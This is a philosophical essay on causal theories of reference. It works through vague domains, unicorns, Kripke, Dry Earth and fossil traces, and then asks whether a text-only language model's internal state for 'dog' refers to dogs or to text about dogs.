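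Vagueness alone would not refute the proposal. Words such as "tall" are vague and still useful, and what a child's symbol refers to may be vague as well. How much precision a theorist needs also depends on the rest of her theory. If C refers to whatever kind shares the most information with it, the exact proportion of cats makes no difference as long as both cats and robot cats are included, because *cat or robot cat* then shares the most. The only boundary that matters is the one at which the first cat is included. If the theorist prefers the more specific kind when two are tied, C refers to robot cats when no cats are included and to both when at least one is. Whether Ivy is wrong about the cat on the wall could then depend on whether a single kitten counts as within an afternoon's walk.

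Fodor's theory of laws does not need such a boundary, since it does not involve counting encounters. Rønning quotes Fodor's remark that one can know that a law connects two properties without having much idea which counterfactuals are true because of it. Fodor could hold that cats cause C as a matter of law and leave open whether Ivy might have met one last Tuesday. His condition about actual history would not require an answer either, since it depends only on whether she has met a cat.

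A theorist who still wants to use reach could drop the boundary and give each possible encounter a weight. The village cats would count for a lot, the aunt's kitten for less and the wildcat for almost nothing. The natural weight is the chance that Ivy would have had the encounter. We could estimate it from how often girls like her meet cats before they are six, but the answer would depend on whether "girls like her" meant those on the estate, those in the county or those whose parents own a car.

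## Unicorns and other things that cannot be met

Ivy would have met a real cat if someone had taken her to the next village, but nobody can meet a unicorn, however far they travel. Children still think about unicorns, and a thought about a unicorn differs from a thought about a dragon. A causal theorist who counts only the instances within a thinker's reach has to explain how children can have these thoughts and what makes them different.

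Suppose a boy called Sam knows about unicorns and dragons from picture books. Let U be the firing pattern that occurs when he looks at a picture of a unicorn or thinks about unicorns, and let V be the corresponding pattern for dragons. The practically reachable domain contains no unicorns or dragons, so under the schema neither symbol refers to anything. If the schema didn't require a kind to have at least one instance, both symbols would meet the condition for *unicorn*, *dragon* and every other empty kind. Either way, reference doesn't distinguish U from V.

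Sam can reach pictures of unicorns, such as those in his book, and these do cause U. But if U referred to the pictures, he would be wrong to think that there are no unicorns, because the pictures exist.

Causal theorists sometimes reply that their condition is only sufficient for content, so a symbol that fails to meet it may get its content in some other way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that they usually say this about numbers, which are abstract and cannot cause anything. It calls the reply ad hoc when applied to unicorns, which would be ordinary physical things if they existed.

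### Laws without instances

A law can hold even if it has no instances. Newton's first law concerns bodies on which no force acts, and there may be no such bodies, but the law still describes how one would move. Similarly, it could be a law that unicorns cause U, although there are no unicorns. On this view, which the encyclopedia suggests as one possible solution, laws connect properties, and a property need not have instances. The laws would also distinguish Sam's two symbols, since a unicorn in the garden would cause U and a dragon would cause V.

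A law in this sense cannot be true only because there are no unicorns. It has to cover what unicorns would do if there were any, so the theorist has to count merely possible ones. Fodor can do this easily because his theory does not limit which instances count. Someone who counts only reachable instances would have to give up that limit.

Fodor would still have to show that pictures cause U only because unicorns would, and it is hard to see why this should be true rather than the reverse. Someone could alter Sam's brain so that only solid animals caused U, or so that only flat pictures did, and neither change seems smaller. Pictures are also the only things of the right shape that have ever caused U.

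The law-based answer does not cover individuals either. Some nineteenth-century astronomers believed in a planet called Vulcan inside the orbit of Mercury. As the encyclopedia points out, laws relate properties, so no law connects a symbol with a particular planet such as Vulcan.

Jacob (2020), in *Coping with informational atomism*, says that words such as "unicorn", "witch" and "mermaid" fail to express a genuine property because nothing can satisfy them. Some phrases do fail to pick out a property that could figure in a law. Fodor invented the term "H-particle", for example, which applies to every particle in the universe whenever a certain dime in his pocket is heads up. But the fact that there are no unicorns doesn't show that there couldn't be any, which takes a further argument.

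### Kripke's unicorns

Kripke (1980) argues in *Naming and Necessity* that there is no possible situation in which there are unicorns. He starts with tigers. There could have been an animal that looked exactly like a tiger but had the internal structure of a reptile, and it would not have been a tiger. Kripke takes the unicorns of the myth to be a particular species too, but the myth contains too little information about their internal structure to determine which one. Various possible species would have the right appearance, including mammals, reptiles and amphibians, and there is no reason to identify unicorns with any one of them over the others.

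If he is right, widening the domain does not help, because even the metaphysically possible domain contains no unicorns and U still refers to nothing. The same presumably holds for dragons, so U and V are still indistinguishable.

Kripke treats fictional people similarly in *Vacuous Names and Fictional Entities*, a 1973 talk. He says that Charles Darwin might have made an excellent London detective and done what Sherlock Holmes does in the stories. Darwin still would not have been Holmes, because many other people could have done the same things and nothing would make any one of them Holmes.

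Kripke admitted that his view of unicorns "doesn't ever convince anyone". *Comments on Naming and Necessity* quotes this remark and suggests that an argument is unlikely to help, since the question seems to be just whether a word applies to a given case. Kripke's argument depends heavily on his assumption that the myth is about a single species. If a unicorn is any animal with the right appearance, all his candidates qualify. The argument is also less plausible for artefacts. Korman (2006), in *What Externalists Should Say About Dry Earth*, mentions hoverboards, the floating skateboards of science fiction. None exist, but they seem possible, and nobody needs to know their internal structure to say so.

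A causal theorist instead asks what would cause U. If Sam could not tell the mammal, the reptile and the amphibian apart, all three would. Counting every possible animal therefore does give U a referent, the disjunctive kind that includes all these look-alikes. Oscar's symbol for water faced the same problem, but the liquid around him could narrow its referent to H2O. There are no samples of unicorn to narrow U's referent, so a causal theorist who wants U to refer to a single species has no way of choosing one.

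Kripke also argued that discovering animals that looked like unicorns would not prove that unicorns had existed. The resemblance might be a coincidence, so the discoverers would also have to find a historical connection between the animals and the myth. Suppose that horned horses live on a planet nobody can visit. They would cause U if Sam saw them, so on the law-based account they are unicorns. Kripke would deny this because the people who made up the myth had no connection with them. Limiting the domain to things within Sam's reach also excludes them, but only because they are far away. If a ship brought one to Sam's garden, it would enter the domain, though it would still have no connection with the myth.

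Alternatively, U might refer to something that already exists. In his 1973 talk, Kripke says that fictional characters are real but abstract, and that they exist because people have written certain works, much as nations exist because of what people do. A theorist might say that U refers to a mythical species of this sort, which Sam has encountered through books. But Kripke adds that "Hamlet", as the play uses it, purports to refer to a person, not a character. Similarly, a child who is afraid that a dragon will eat him is not afraid of something that authors created.

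### Building empty symbols from simpler ones

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a reply that does not require possible unicorns. U might be a complex symbol made up of symbols for horses, horns and the relation between them. We can encounter horses and horns, so even a restricted domain can give these parts their content, and the content of U follows from theirs. V has different parts, so its content differs. The reply also works for Vulcan, since its symbol could combine symbols for *planet*, *inside* and *the orbit of Mercury*.

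Jacob gives the similar example of a dog with naturally blue hair. Nobody's brain has ever responded to one, but anyone who has symbols for *blue* and *dog* can combine them. He uses this against Fodor, who once held that the conditions for having a simple concept must also be conditions for having any complex concept that contains it, and vice versa. If contact with instances were such a condition, nobody could think about blue dogs. Jacob argues that the simple concepts may require contact with their instances even though the complex one does not.

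For this reply to work, each part must have instances we can meet, or have parts of its own that do. The theorist must also explain how the parts combine, since a horse with a horn on its forehead is different from a horse standing next to a horn. Some combinations involve logical symbols, such as *not* in *horse that does not age*, and nobody can meet an instance of *not*. The encyclopedia suggests that such symbols might get their content from their relations to other symbols. If so, causal facts account for only part of the content of many complex symbols.

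U must also have parts that mean *horse* and *horn*. If Sam acquired U as a single pattern by looking at a picture, an adult's definition of "unicorn" in terms of horses and horns does not give U those parts. If U does mean *horse with a horn*, a mutant horse with a horn would be a unicorn, while Kripke's reptile would not. That may be the right result for Sam's symbol, but the myth need not be about a kind of horse.

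Some empty symbols may also be simple. The encyclopedia describes two examples that Angela Mendelovici has discussed. The first is symbols for colours, which are among the best candidates for simple symbols but have no instances if, as some philosophers believe, physical things have no colours. The second is a symbol for being *intrinsically heavy*, or heavy in every location. Nothing has this property, but a person who attributes it to a rock may reasonably infer that the rock would be hard to lift on the moon. To explain this inference, a psychologist has to say that the symbol stands for a property the rock does not have. Mendelovici needs only the possibility of simple symbols like these, which is hard to rule out even if one could argue that this one has parts, such as *heavy* and *everywhere*.

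### Dry Earth

Dry Earth, another imaginary planet, tests this because its inhabitants have a symbol like our symbol for water but no water. Their brains are like ours, and they seem to see rivers, rain and a clear liquid running from their taps, but this is an illusion, and the planet contains no such liquid. (Korman asks his readers to ignore that bodies like ours contain water.) Oscar's duplicate on Dry Earth also has W, Oscar's symbol for water.

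If only the liquids that the duplicate has met or could meet count, W does not refer to any liquid. It might instead refer to whatever produces the illusion, such as a machine that aliens built. If every liquid that the laws of nature allow counts, W refers to any liquid he could not tell from water, because any such liquid would cause W if he saw it.

Gabriel Segal and Boghossian have used Dry Earth to argue against externalism. Korman defends a strong version of externalism. It holds that nobody can have a concept of a natural kind without causal contact with its instances, and that all possible instances share the physical make-up of the actual ones. This implies that people on Dry Earth lack our concept of water and have a different one, which Korman calls *dwater*.

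Segal argues that an externalist must choose between two accounts of the concept dwater and cannot accept either. The first is that the concept is *motley*, applying to anything with the right superficial properties. Segal thinks this is true, but that an externalist could only say it ad hoc, because externalists deny that our own concept of water applies to every water-like liquid. The second is that the concept is *necessarily vacuous*, so nothing could ever fall under it, which Segal finds plainly counterintuitive.

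Korman replies that externalism is a thesis about natural kinds only. Externalists can treat *food* and *shelter* as motley, and since dwater has no instances it is not a natural-kind concept either. They can also decide about empty concepts one at a time, so they can hold that unicorns are impossible and hoverboards are not. He suggests that our word "water" follows a set of *default conditionals*:

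- If all our samples have the same composition, "water" applies only to things with that composition.
- If their composition varies widely, for example because the Pacific is H2O and the Atlantic is something else, it applies to anything superficially like water.
- If there are no samples, it applies to anything with the properties that we believed water to have.

Korman supports the last conditional by imagining that our water turns out to be an illusion, which ends, and that years later a liquid with all the familiar properties of water begins to fall as rain. He thinks we would be right to say that there was finally real water in our bathtubs. Other externalists disagree and would replace the last conditional with one that makes the concept necessarily vacuous, and Korman doesn't insist on his own view. He argues that people on Dry Earth have the same dispositions as us, so their word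 "water" means whatever ours would mean if our water were an illusion.

Boghossian asks instead whether dwater is a simple concept or a compound of others, such as *clear*, *odourless* and *liquid*. If it is a compound, then the same word, with the same role in the same kind of brain, expresses a simple concept on Earth and a compound one on Dry Earth. He thinks this is impossible because the structure of a concept depends only on what is inside the thinker.

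In one of Korman's counterexamples, Oscar hears "H2O" as the unbroken word "aichtuwo" and relies on chemists who use it as a compound, while his duplicate relies on experts who use it as a simple name. The example may work for public words, but it is less convincing for firing patterns, whose parts, if any, are in the head. Korman recognises that people who believe in a mental language usually assume that a mental symbol's parts are in the head, and that they would have to give this up if he is right.

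Boghossian says an externalist can't specify what W refers to if W is simple. *Twin Earth, Dry Earth, and Knowing the Width of Water* answers that a simple concept can apply to exactly the same things as a long description. For example, someone could learn *bachelor* first, and learn *unmarried* later as what bachelors and spinsters have in common. Her concept *bachelor* would apply to all and only unmarried men without having *unmarried* as a part. Likewise, W could be simple and still apply to any clear, odourless liquid that flows in rivers and from taps. Korman expects most externalists to prefer a simple concept too.

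A causal theorist can't adopt all of Korman's defence, because Korman thinks the default conditionals reflect what speakers tacitly intend their words to mean, and intentions already have content. But she could use a rule of the same form. The samples a thinker has met determine the kind his symbol refers to, and if he has met none, every instance that the laws of nature allow counts. Under this rule, W refers to H2O in Oscar and to any water-like liquid in his duplicate on Dry Earth.

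Suppose it starts to rain H2O on Dry Earth. After the first shower, the rule excludes XYZ, so the content of W changes. At least this change follows from contact with a liquid. If the rule depended on which liquids were within reach instead of on past contact, an undiscovered puddle behind a hill would be enough to change the content of W.

### Traces, reports and things beyond contact

We cannot meet unicorns because they never existed. Dinosaurs existed and left bones, footprints and eggs that people can still find. Other things exist but can never affect us. For example, light from some very distant regions will never reach us because space is expanding.

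| What is out of reach | Example | In the reachable domain if traces and reports count? | In the nomically possible domain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Things that never existed | Unicorns | No | Only if some possible animal would be a unicorn |
| Things that left traces | Dinosaurs | Yes | Yes |
| Things that can never affect us | An animal that lives only in a region whose light will never reach us | No | Yes |

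Most people have never dug up a fossil, so their contact with dinosaurs also depends on reports. Kripke thought that the name of a species or a substance can pass from one speaker to the next, so people who have seen little or no gold can still refer to it. According to Jacob, Fodor treated experts as instruments. A person who can't tell an elm from a beech can ask a botanist, just as someone can look at a star through a telescope. On Fodor's view, botanists and telescopes make the link between a symbol and its referent more reliable, but they aren't part of what the symbol means.

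Traces raise a separate problem, because people encounter fossils rather than dinosaurs. Suppose a museum visitor's symbol T occurs only when she sees dinosaur bones. If the bones stopped causing T, dinosaurs could no longer cause it. But if dinosaurs had not produced such bones, bones of the same shape from another source would still cause T. The link between dinosaurs and T therefore depends on the link between bones and T, and not the other way round, so on Fodor's theory T seems to refer to bones. The encyclopedia discusses a similar problem about light on the retina.

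Dretske's definition helps exclude *bone* as the meaning of T if T also occurs in response to footprints and eggs, because T then doesn't carry the information that there is a bone. T may still carry the information that there was a dinosaur, provided that Dretske can discount the possibility of forgery. But the definition doesn't exclude *dinosaur trace*, since bones, footprints and eggs are all traces of dinosaurs.

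Something can also look like a trace of a thing that does not exist. Astronomers inferred that Neptune existed from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, before anyone had identified it through a telescope. Some later used similar reasoning to explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit by another planet, Vulcan, which does not exist. A theorist who accepts that traces can fix reference can therefore say that a symbol for Neptune referred to a planet before anyone had identified it, but she needs composition to give a symbol for Vulcan any content.

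Things that can never affect us leave no traces here, but a symbol can still refer to them if we have met other things of the same kind. The galaxies we can see are enough to determine the kind, so a symbol for galaxies also covers those whose light will never reach us. A restricted domain excludes only kinds whose instances are all out of contact, and we can still describe many of these by combining symbols for things we have met. Numbers can't affect anything anywhere, so no domain in the table would help fix what a symbol for the number seven refers to.

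Neither domain in the table works for every symbol. The nomically possible domain includes instances for W on Dry Earth, but in Oscar it makes W cover XYZ as well, if the laws allow that liquid. The reachable domain excludes XYZ while it is out of reach, but leaves W without a referent on Dry Earth. Only simple symbols need a domain of their own, because complex symbols get their content from their parts. The rule that seems to handle these cases best uses samples where there are any, and every lawful possibility where there are none.

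Someone might object that this is two theories. Korman considers a similar objection to Peter Ludlow's view that "George Washington" refers directly to a man while "Sherlock Holmes" has the content of a description. He answers that the same conditional rule applies to both names and only their circumstances differ. A causal theorist can say the same about W on Earth and on Dry Earth, but she must then accept that a thinker can't always tell by reflection which part of the rule applies to his symbol. People on Dry Earth believe they have met samples of a single liquid, so they would confidently choose the wrong part.

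## The internal state for "dog" in a model trained only on text

Unlike unicorns, dogs exist, but they have no way to directly affect a language model trained only on text. They can affect it only through what people write. A causal theorist has to decide whether that is the right kind of causal connection for reference.

### From a dog to an activation

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe how it processes them. The model first replaces each token with an *embedding*, a long list of numbers. At this stage the embedding for "dog" is the same in "The dog barked" as in "I ate a hot dog". The embeddings then pass through many layers, and at each layer every embedding takes in information from the tokens before it. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, explains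 this step, called *self-attention*, as a weighted sum. In simplified form, the new embedding for token i is

eᵢ′ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ V eⱼ,

where eⱼ is the old embedding for token j, V is a table of numbers that the model has learned, and aᵢⱼ is token j's share in the sum. The shares add up to 1, and a token gets a larger share if its embedding matches that of token i in ways the model has learned to look for. After several layers, the numbers for "dog" in "hot dog" can differ a good deal from those for the animal. The model uses the final embedding to give each possible next token a probability.

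The model's *activations* are the numbers it computes while processing one input. Its *weights* are the tables of numbers it has learned, which stay fixed while people use it. Engineers train the model by showing it the beginning of an existing text and adjusting the weights slightly to make the token that came next more probable. They repeat this over an enormous amount of text. Most chatbots then go through *fine-tuning*, in which ratings of the model's answers guide further adjustments.

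Let A be a pattern of activation that occurs when the model processes text about dogs. "Labrador", "puppy" and the French "chien" all produce it, but "hot dog" does not. A symbol like this is realistic, since Goldstein and Levinstein report that researchers who traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's computations found the same core features active for the same concept in English, French and Chinese.

Dogs are connected to A by a chain:

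dog → writer → text → activation.

The chain from dogs to A operates both in training and in use. People who had heard dogs bark wrote "dog" near "bark", and training on such patterns shaped the model's weights so that it has A. Later, a user sees a dog and types about it, and that text causes A to occur.

### Four ways a dog might make a difference

Suppose someone sits a dog in front of the machine. A does not occur, because the model has no input channel that a dog can act on. The dog is a metre away but isn't practically reachable. Widening the domain to every dog that the laws of nature allow makes no difference, because none of them would cause A by sitting there either. The weights haven't changed, so the symbol is still the same. If only direct contact counts, A does not refer to any animal.

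Suppose instead that a user named Rosa sees a dog in the park and types "There's a huge dog by the pond." A occurs, and without the dog she would have typed something else. The weights are again the same, and people send messages like this every day, so the dog is practically reachable if mediated contact counts. Fodor treated botanists and telescopes as instruments, and Rosa could be one too, though an unreliable one. Most people who see a dog don't report it to a language model, and some people write about dogs they made up. If Nell typed about the fox she mistook for a dog at dusk, the fox would cause A.

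If dogs had always been silent, nobody would have written that dogs bark, and training on the different text would have produced different weights. This shows how much the model depends on what dogs were like. But nobody can now change the past, and a world where dogs were always silent is not a nearby one. Worlds with smaller differences are nearby. For example, if one dog had not bitten a postman, a local newspaper would have had one fewer story, and some of the weights might have differed very slightly.

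It is unclear whether a model with different weights would have the same symbol. A pattern that occurs with text about dogs in one network may have no use in another, so we would have to match the two models' symbols by their roles. Dogs also affect the symbol through what writers believed about them. For example, many people have written that dogs see only in black and white, which is false, and a model can learn this mistake along with the facts.

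Finally, suppose that engineers add a camera. The camera alone achieves nothing, because the model has not learned to use pixels. A may not survive if the engineers retrain the whole network, but they may not need to. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes work by Merullo and colleagues, who trained only a linear projection, a simple conversion of an image model's numbers into a language model's input. This was often enough to produce accurate captions. If the language model's weights stay the same, a dog in front of the camera could cause the original A. Such a dog is still not practically reachable for the current model, because it has no camera.

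| Supposition | Practically reachable? | Same symbol? | Content it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dog sits in front of the machine | No | Yes | Nothing |
| A user sees a dog and types about it | Yes, if reports count | Yes | Dog, or text about dogs |
| Dogs had always been different | No | Unclear | Dog, or what people believed about dogs |
| Engineers add a camera | Not for the model as it is | Yes, if its weights stay the same | Dog, or picture of a dog |

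The result for Oscar and Ivy depended on how far the domain extended, but for the model it depends more on whether causing A through reports counts. If it doesn't, no dog causes A in actual history, within practical reach or anywhere else the laws of nature allow, as long as we leave the model as it is. A then refers to text about dogs, or to nothing if a theorist doesn't let symbols refer to the system's own inputs. If it does count, dogs are among the causes of A in all these domains, but so is text about dogs.

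A very wide domain also includes look-alikes. XYZ had to look and taste like water for Oscar to mistake it for water, but a language model could mistake an animal for a dog if people *described* it as we describe dogs. People on another planet could have written exactly what we have written, but about animals that differ from dogs in a way nobody has mentioned. The same training there would produce a model with the same weights as ours. If the domain includes every animal that the laws of nature allow, A refers to both dogs and these other animals. Limiting the domain to actual history excludes the other animals, because they did not cause any of the text that our model learned from.

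### Why dog and not text about dogs

If we let reports count, we still have to explain why A refers to dogs and not to the text that comes between dogs and the model. Perception raises the same difficulty, the *sensory-projection problem*. When Nell sees a dog, light from the dog forms a pattern on her retina, and the pattern causes S, her symbol for dogs. A perfect hologram could produce the same pattern and so cause S too. S might therefore refer to the pattern, or to anything that looks like a dog.

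For a language model we can state the problem exactly. The model computes its activations from the text and its weights, so with the weights fixed,

P(A | text, dog) = P(A | text, no dog).

Once Rosa has typed her sentence, it makes no difference to A whether she saw a dog, imagined one or copied the sentence from a novel. In statistical terms, the text *screens off* the dog from A.

This causes trouble for a theory on which a symbol refers to whatever it shares the most information with. Suppose people send 1,000 messages, and A occurs in response to the 100 that are about dogs and to no others. Forty of those 100 writers have a dog in view, and so do forty of the other 900. By the mutual information formula used earlier for Ivy, A shares about 0.47 bits with the message's being about dogs, but only 0.07 bits with the presence of a dog. No other fact about dogs could share more than 0.47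 bits with A, because that is all the information A contains in this example. Asymmetric dependence doesn't help either, since dogs cause A only because text about dogs does.

Someone who thinks A refers to dogs could point to how varied the texts are. "My Labrador sheds", "Le chien dort" and "Beware of the dog" have little in common as strings of letters, but they belong together because they are all about dogs. So even a theorist who says that A refers to text has to mention dogs to explain which text she means. One could make a similar reply about vision, because a dog produces different visual patterns when it runs, sleeps or turns its head.

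The variety of sentences rules out any single one as the referent, but A could still refer to the whole class of sentences about dogs, just as the museum visitor's symbol could still refer to dinosaur traces. A theorist needs a reason to choose dogs, the more distant cause, and many look for one in what the symbol is for. A frog's symbol is for catching the fly, not the light the fly reflects, but it is less obvious what A is for.

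### Information and a history of training

Coelho Mollo and Millière look for the answer in the model's training. They start from the *symbol grounding problem*, which Stevan Harnad described in 1990. Imagine trying to learn Chinese from nothing but a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese. Each entry would lead to more characters, and never to the things the characters stand for. Language models compute with lists of numbers, or vectors, but their numbers seem to be in the same position as the characters. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the *vector grounding problem*. They set out two conditions that an internal state must meet if it is to refer to something, and believe that most current theories of representation agree on them:

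1. The state carries information about the thing, because of some causal connection between them.
2. Learning or selection gave the state the function of carrying that information.

Requiring a representation to have a function makes error possible. Some neurons in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges, so they misrepresent if they fire when no edge is there.

For the causal connection, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely on testimony. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they have learned about it from others. A language model is another link in such a chain of testimony. In a later blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that language models depend completely on this indirect contact, and call that a substantial difference from biological cases.

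The function is harder to supply. A model trained to predict text succeeds when it predicts the right token, so its history seems to give its states functions that concern text. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore turn to *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a kind of fine-tuning. People rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt, partly by how truthful they are. Engineers train a second model to predict these rankings, then adjust the language model so that its answers get high scores from the second model. If the language model answers that dogs have five legs, the raters rank that answer lower because of what dogs are like, even though the sentence is good English. Training therefore tends to keep the states that help the model give true answers.

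On this account, what the internal state refers to depends on actual history, including the dogs that people wrote about and the facts about dogs that made the rated answers true or false. We don't need to ask what would happen if a dog were in front of the machine.

But facts about dogs can affect a rating only through what the rater believes. If all the raters believed that dogs see only in black and white, they would reward that answer, and training would favour the states that led to it. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that raters are usually right and are instructed to reward truth. As in Nell's lessons, this reply relies on what the teachers know and intend. That is less of a problem here, because a theorist who already has an account of human thought may use it to explain a machine's.

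A second difficulty is that A formed before fine-tuning, while the model was learning to predict text. If the raters ask many questions about cats and none about dogs, fine-tuning gives the model's symbol for cats a function that concerns cats, but it may not give A any function. It would be odd if this gap in the questions meant that the model could refer to cats but not to dogs. Coelho Mollo and Millière could say that the raters select for truthful answers in general, and that A contributes to these along with the model's other symbols. But then they need to explain how such a general function makes A refer to dogs in particular.

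They also think a model's states may acquire a function for the length of one exchange. A user can put examples of a task into a prompt, and the model can then do the task without any change to its weights. Its states may acquire a function this way if the examples set a standard that depends on the world. In the later post, they tentatively suggest that predicting text might be enough in narrow domains such as board games.

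### Causal ancestry and present contact

Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, accepts that things in the world are among the distant causes of a model's weights, but thinks this is the wrong kind of connection. A detector in a frog fires when a fly crosses the frog's field of view and stops when the fly leaves. Nothing like this connects a language model's states with dogs. He makes a similar objection about selection. The frog that represented the fly also needed to catch it, and frogs whose detectors misfired went hungry. A language model's training selects for text that people approve of. The raters know about the world, but the model receives only a score from them for a piece of text.

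Cojocariu illustrates this with settlers who take a language model to Mars. Their language soon changes, because "outside" now means a place where they cannot breathe. The model still suggests stepping outside for fresh air, and he thinks it will change only when engineers train it on text the settlers have written.

But a settler can also tell the model in a prompt that she is on Mars. Her message would change the model's activations at once, and a capable model should then stop recommending fresh air. The model is in contact with Mars through her, as it is with the dog by the pond through Rosa. This connection is more than ancestry, though it is less direct than the frog's with the fly and depends on someone choosing to type a message.

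Requiring present contact in general would also exclude too much, because no dodo can now affect what anyone thinks about dodos. Cojocariu could reply that people have symbols for birds and feathers that are in contact with things, and can build a symbol for dodos from these, as Sam could for unicorns. A text-only model has no such symbols. Cojocariu thinks reference has to begin with an organism's own encounters, whereas Coelho Mollo and Millière think a system can inherit all its contact from others. I find it hard to see an argument that would settle this without assuming one of the two views. The dictionary example doesn't settle it, because the chain from A does lead out of the text to writers and dogs.

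Cojocariu also compares a model's states with a photograph of a cat, which preserves the structure of the scene but, in his view, does not refer to the cat. If Stampe was right about the photograph of Judy and her twin, though, a causal connection that ended when the shutter closed can still determine what a picture is of. Cojocariu then says language models are more like a computer-generated image with no particular cat behind it. That comparison is hard to reconcile with his view that people's encounters with the world helped shape the models' weights.

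Goldstein and Levinstein reply to a simpler objection, that a state can represent only what acts on the system directly. They argue that cats cause activations indirectly, because cats cause text and text causes activations. They add that a theory of representation has to allow for several kinds of causal connection anyway. In Stampe's example, a barometer represents a coming storm although the storm doesn't cause the reading, since a fall in air pressure causes both. These examples show that a state can represent something distant, but not why we should prefer that referent to a nearer one. The barometer also carries information about air pressure, and the chain from cats to activations also contains text. Goldstein and Levinstein consider it an open question exactly what language models represent.

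They also suggest that a capable model might form hypotheses about what produced its text, much as scientists do about things too small to see. They cite an experiment in which Shai and colleagues (2024) trained networks only on the tokens produced by a process with hidden states. The networks' activations nevertheless came to encode the probability of each hidden state, in the geometric pattern that the theory of ideal prediction implies. The activations also carried more information about the future than the networks needed to predict the next token.

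This makes it more plausible that learning to predict text can favour states that track the source of the text. If tracking facts about dogs helps a model predict sentences about dogs, training can favour states that track those facts. However, the networks in the experiment computed their probabilities from the tokens alone, so the hidden process still affected those probabilities only through the tokens. We can describe the networks' states as being about the process or about patterns in the tokens, and the experiment doesn't settle which description is right.

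### Søgaard's positions

In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) distinguishes *inferential* semantics, which concerns how expressions relate to one another, from *referential* semantics, which concerns how they relate to things. Knowing that every Labrador is a dog is an example of the first. He finds five positions in the debate.

| Position | Some of those Søgaard lists | What it suggests about A |
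|---|---|---|
| Language models have syntax but no semantics | Searle; Bender and Koller | It has no content |
| They have inferential semantics only | Piantadosi and Hill; Baggio and Murphy | It has a role among other symbols but does not refer to dogs |
| They also refer, because their internal structure matches the world's | Pavlick; Lyre | It refers to dogs if it has the right place in that structure |
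| They also refer, because they belong to chains of communication | Cappelen and Dever; Mandelkern and Linzen | It refers to dogs because writers did |
| They refer only after training on human feedback | Butlin; Coelho Mollo and Millière | It refers to dogs in chatbots only |

Søgaard defends a sixth position, that internal structure and chains of communication both contribute to reference in chatbots and in the models they are built from. He thinks structure is the more natural explanation for colours, and chains of communication for proper names.

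Søgaard argues against limiting reference to chatbots by imagining a model already so good at dialogue that fine-tuning changes none of its weights. The files from before and after fine-tuning are identical, but on the view he rejects, only the second would refer to anything. He considers it absurd that, if people then copied both files many times, some copies would refer and others would not, although nobody could find a difference between them.

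Theories based on history already give results like this for Swampman, and Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept the same about files. The example raises a different problem for them. The ratings had no effect on the weights, so the ratings can't explain why A is there. Coelho Mollo and Millière could say that the ratings would have removed A if it had led to false answers, but that relies on what would have happened as well as on what did. Placing them firmly in the last row of the table may also be unfair, since they allow that prompts, and perhaps prediction alone, can sometimes provide what is needed.

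Søgaard also thinks that chains of communication are too easy to join. Suppose a model learns from its training only that a capital letter often follows a full stop. It has the same connection with the people who wrote the text as a good model does. If that connection is enough for understanding, the bad model understands the text too. This objection is serious for a claim about whole models but less serious for a claim about A, because the bad model has no state that occurs specifically with text about dogs, and so has nothing that could refer to them.

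### The printed word and the internal symbol

Part of this debate concerns the words a model prints, not its internal states. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that the words could be meaningful even if the model has no psychology, provided it belongs to our linguistic community. Goldstein and Levinstein compare the model to someone who reads French sentences aloud without knowing the language. Whether the sentences mean anything when he says them is a separate question from what he is thinking.

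Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy replied in a 2024 paper, which they called an internalist rejoinder. As Søgaard describes it, they argue that external factors such as chains of speakers can't explain reference in general, though they seem to accept such explanations for some parts of speech. They conclude that language models have only inferential semantics. If so, the word "dog" printed by a model would be related to "bark" and "puppy" in the right ways without referring to any animal.

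Grindrod separates words from thoughts more sharply. He doubts that language models can be sources of mental content, but argues that their words are meaningful because they depend on an existing language. He relies partly on Gareth Evans's account of names, in which some speakers are *producers*, whose dealings with the bearer of a name help sustain its use. Grindrod thinks that a language model can use a name meaningfully but can't be a producer. If he is right about words, the "dog" that a chatbot prints can refer to dogs even if A refers only to text.

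The content of A matters because beliefs and desires are internal states about things. If a model's states referred only to text, it could not believe that dogs bark or want a dog to be fed, though it might have beliefs and desires about text. Goldstein and Levinstein connect this with *moral patiency*, the status of something that can be harmed, because on an important view, harm depends on whether desires are satisfied. They add that moral patiency may also require consciousness. Desires require stable dispositions to act as well as representations, and Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence about those dispositions inconclusive. Coelho Mollo and Millière also deny that having states with content is enough for having a mind. So if A refers to dogs, that removes one obstacle to the model's having desires about dogs, but it does not show that the model has any.

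### When text models and image models match

The main evidence for the argument from structure comes from experiments that compare different models. Li, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard compared 12 language models trained only on text with 14 models trained only on images. Coelho Mollo and Millière report that the experimenters could learn accurate linear mappings between the two kinds of model, and that larger models matched better. A linear mapping transforms a whole set of vectors together, for example by rotating or stretching it, so it cannot move each vector independently. If such a mapping takes many text vectors close to the vectors for the right pictures, the two models must have arranged their vectors in similar ways.

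Patel and Pavlick found something similar for colours. They gave the text-only model GPT-3 some colour words with codes for their amounts of red, green and blue. After examples of reds, it could also predict the codes for blues. They repeated the test with rotated colour codes to check that GPT-3 was not just recalling memorised codes. Søgaard adds that similar structures in different languages let researchers match words in one with words in the other without starting from a dictionary.

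In all these cases, the similarity is between patterns of relations. The vector for "dog" is nothing like a dog, but it may be close to the vector for "wolf" and far from the one for "teapot". Max Newman pointed out in 1928 that matching structures are easy to find if we can choose any relations we like. Søgaard answers that the match is not trivial here, because researchers use a fixed measure of distance rather than choosing one to suit each case. Coelho Mollo and Millière still think a match in structure isn't enough for reference without the right causes and history.

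The match also bears on whether the internal state refers to dogs or to text about dogs. Photographs of dogs are very different from sentences about them, but dogs are a cause of both. If networks trained separately on photographs and sentences develop similar structures, a good explanation is that both structures reflect dogs. However, human interests could explain part of the match, because people chose what to photograph and what to write about. A mapping between the networks may also work well on average and still map "dog" to pictures of wolves.

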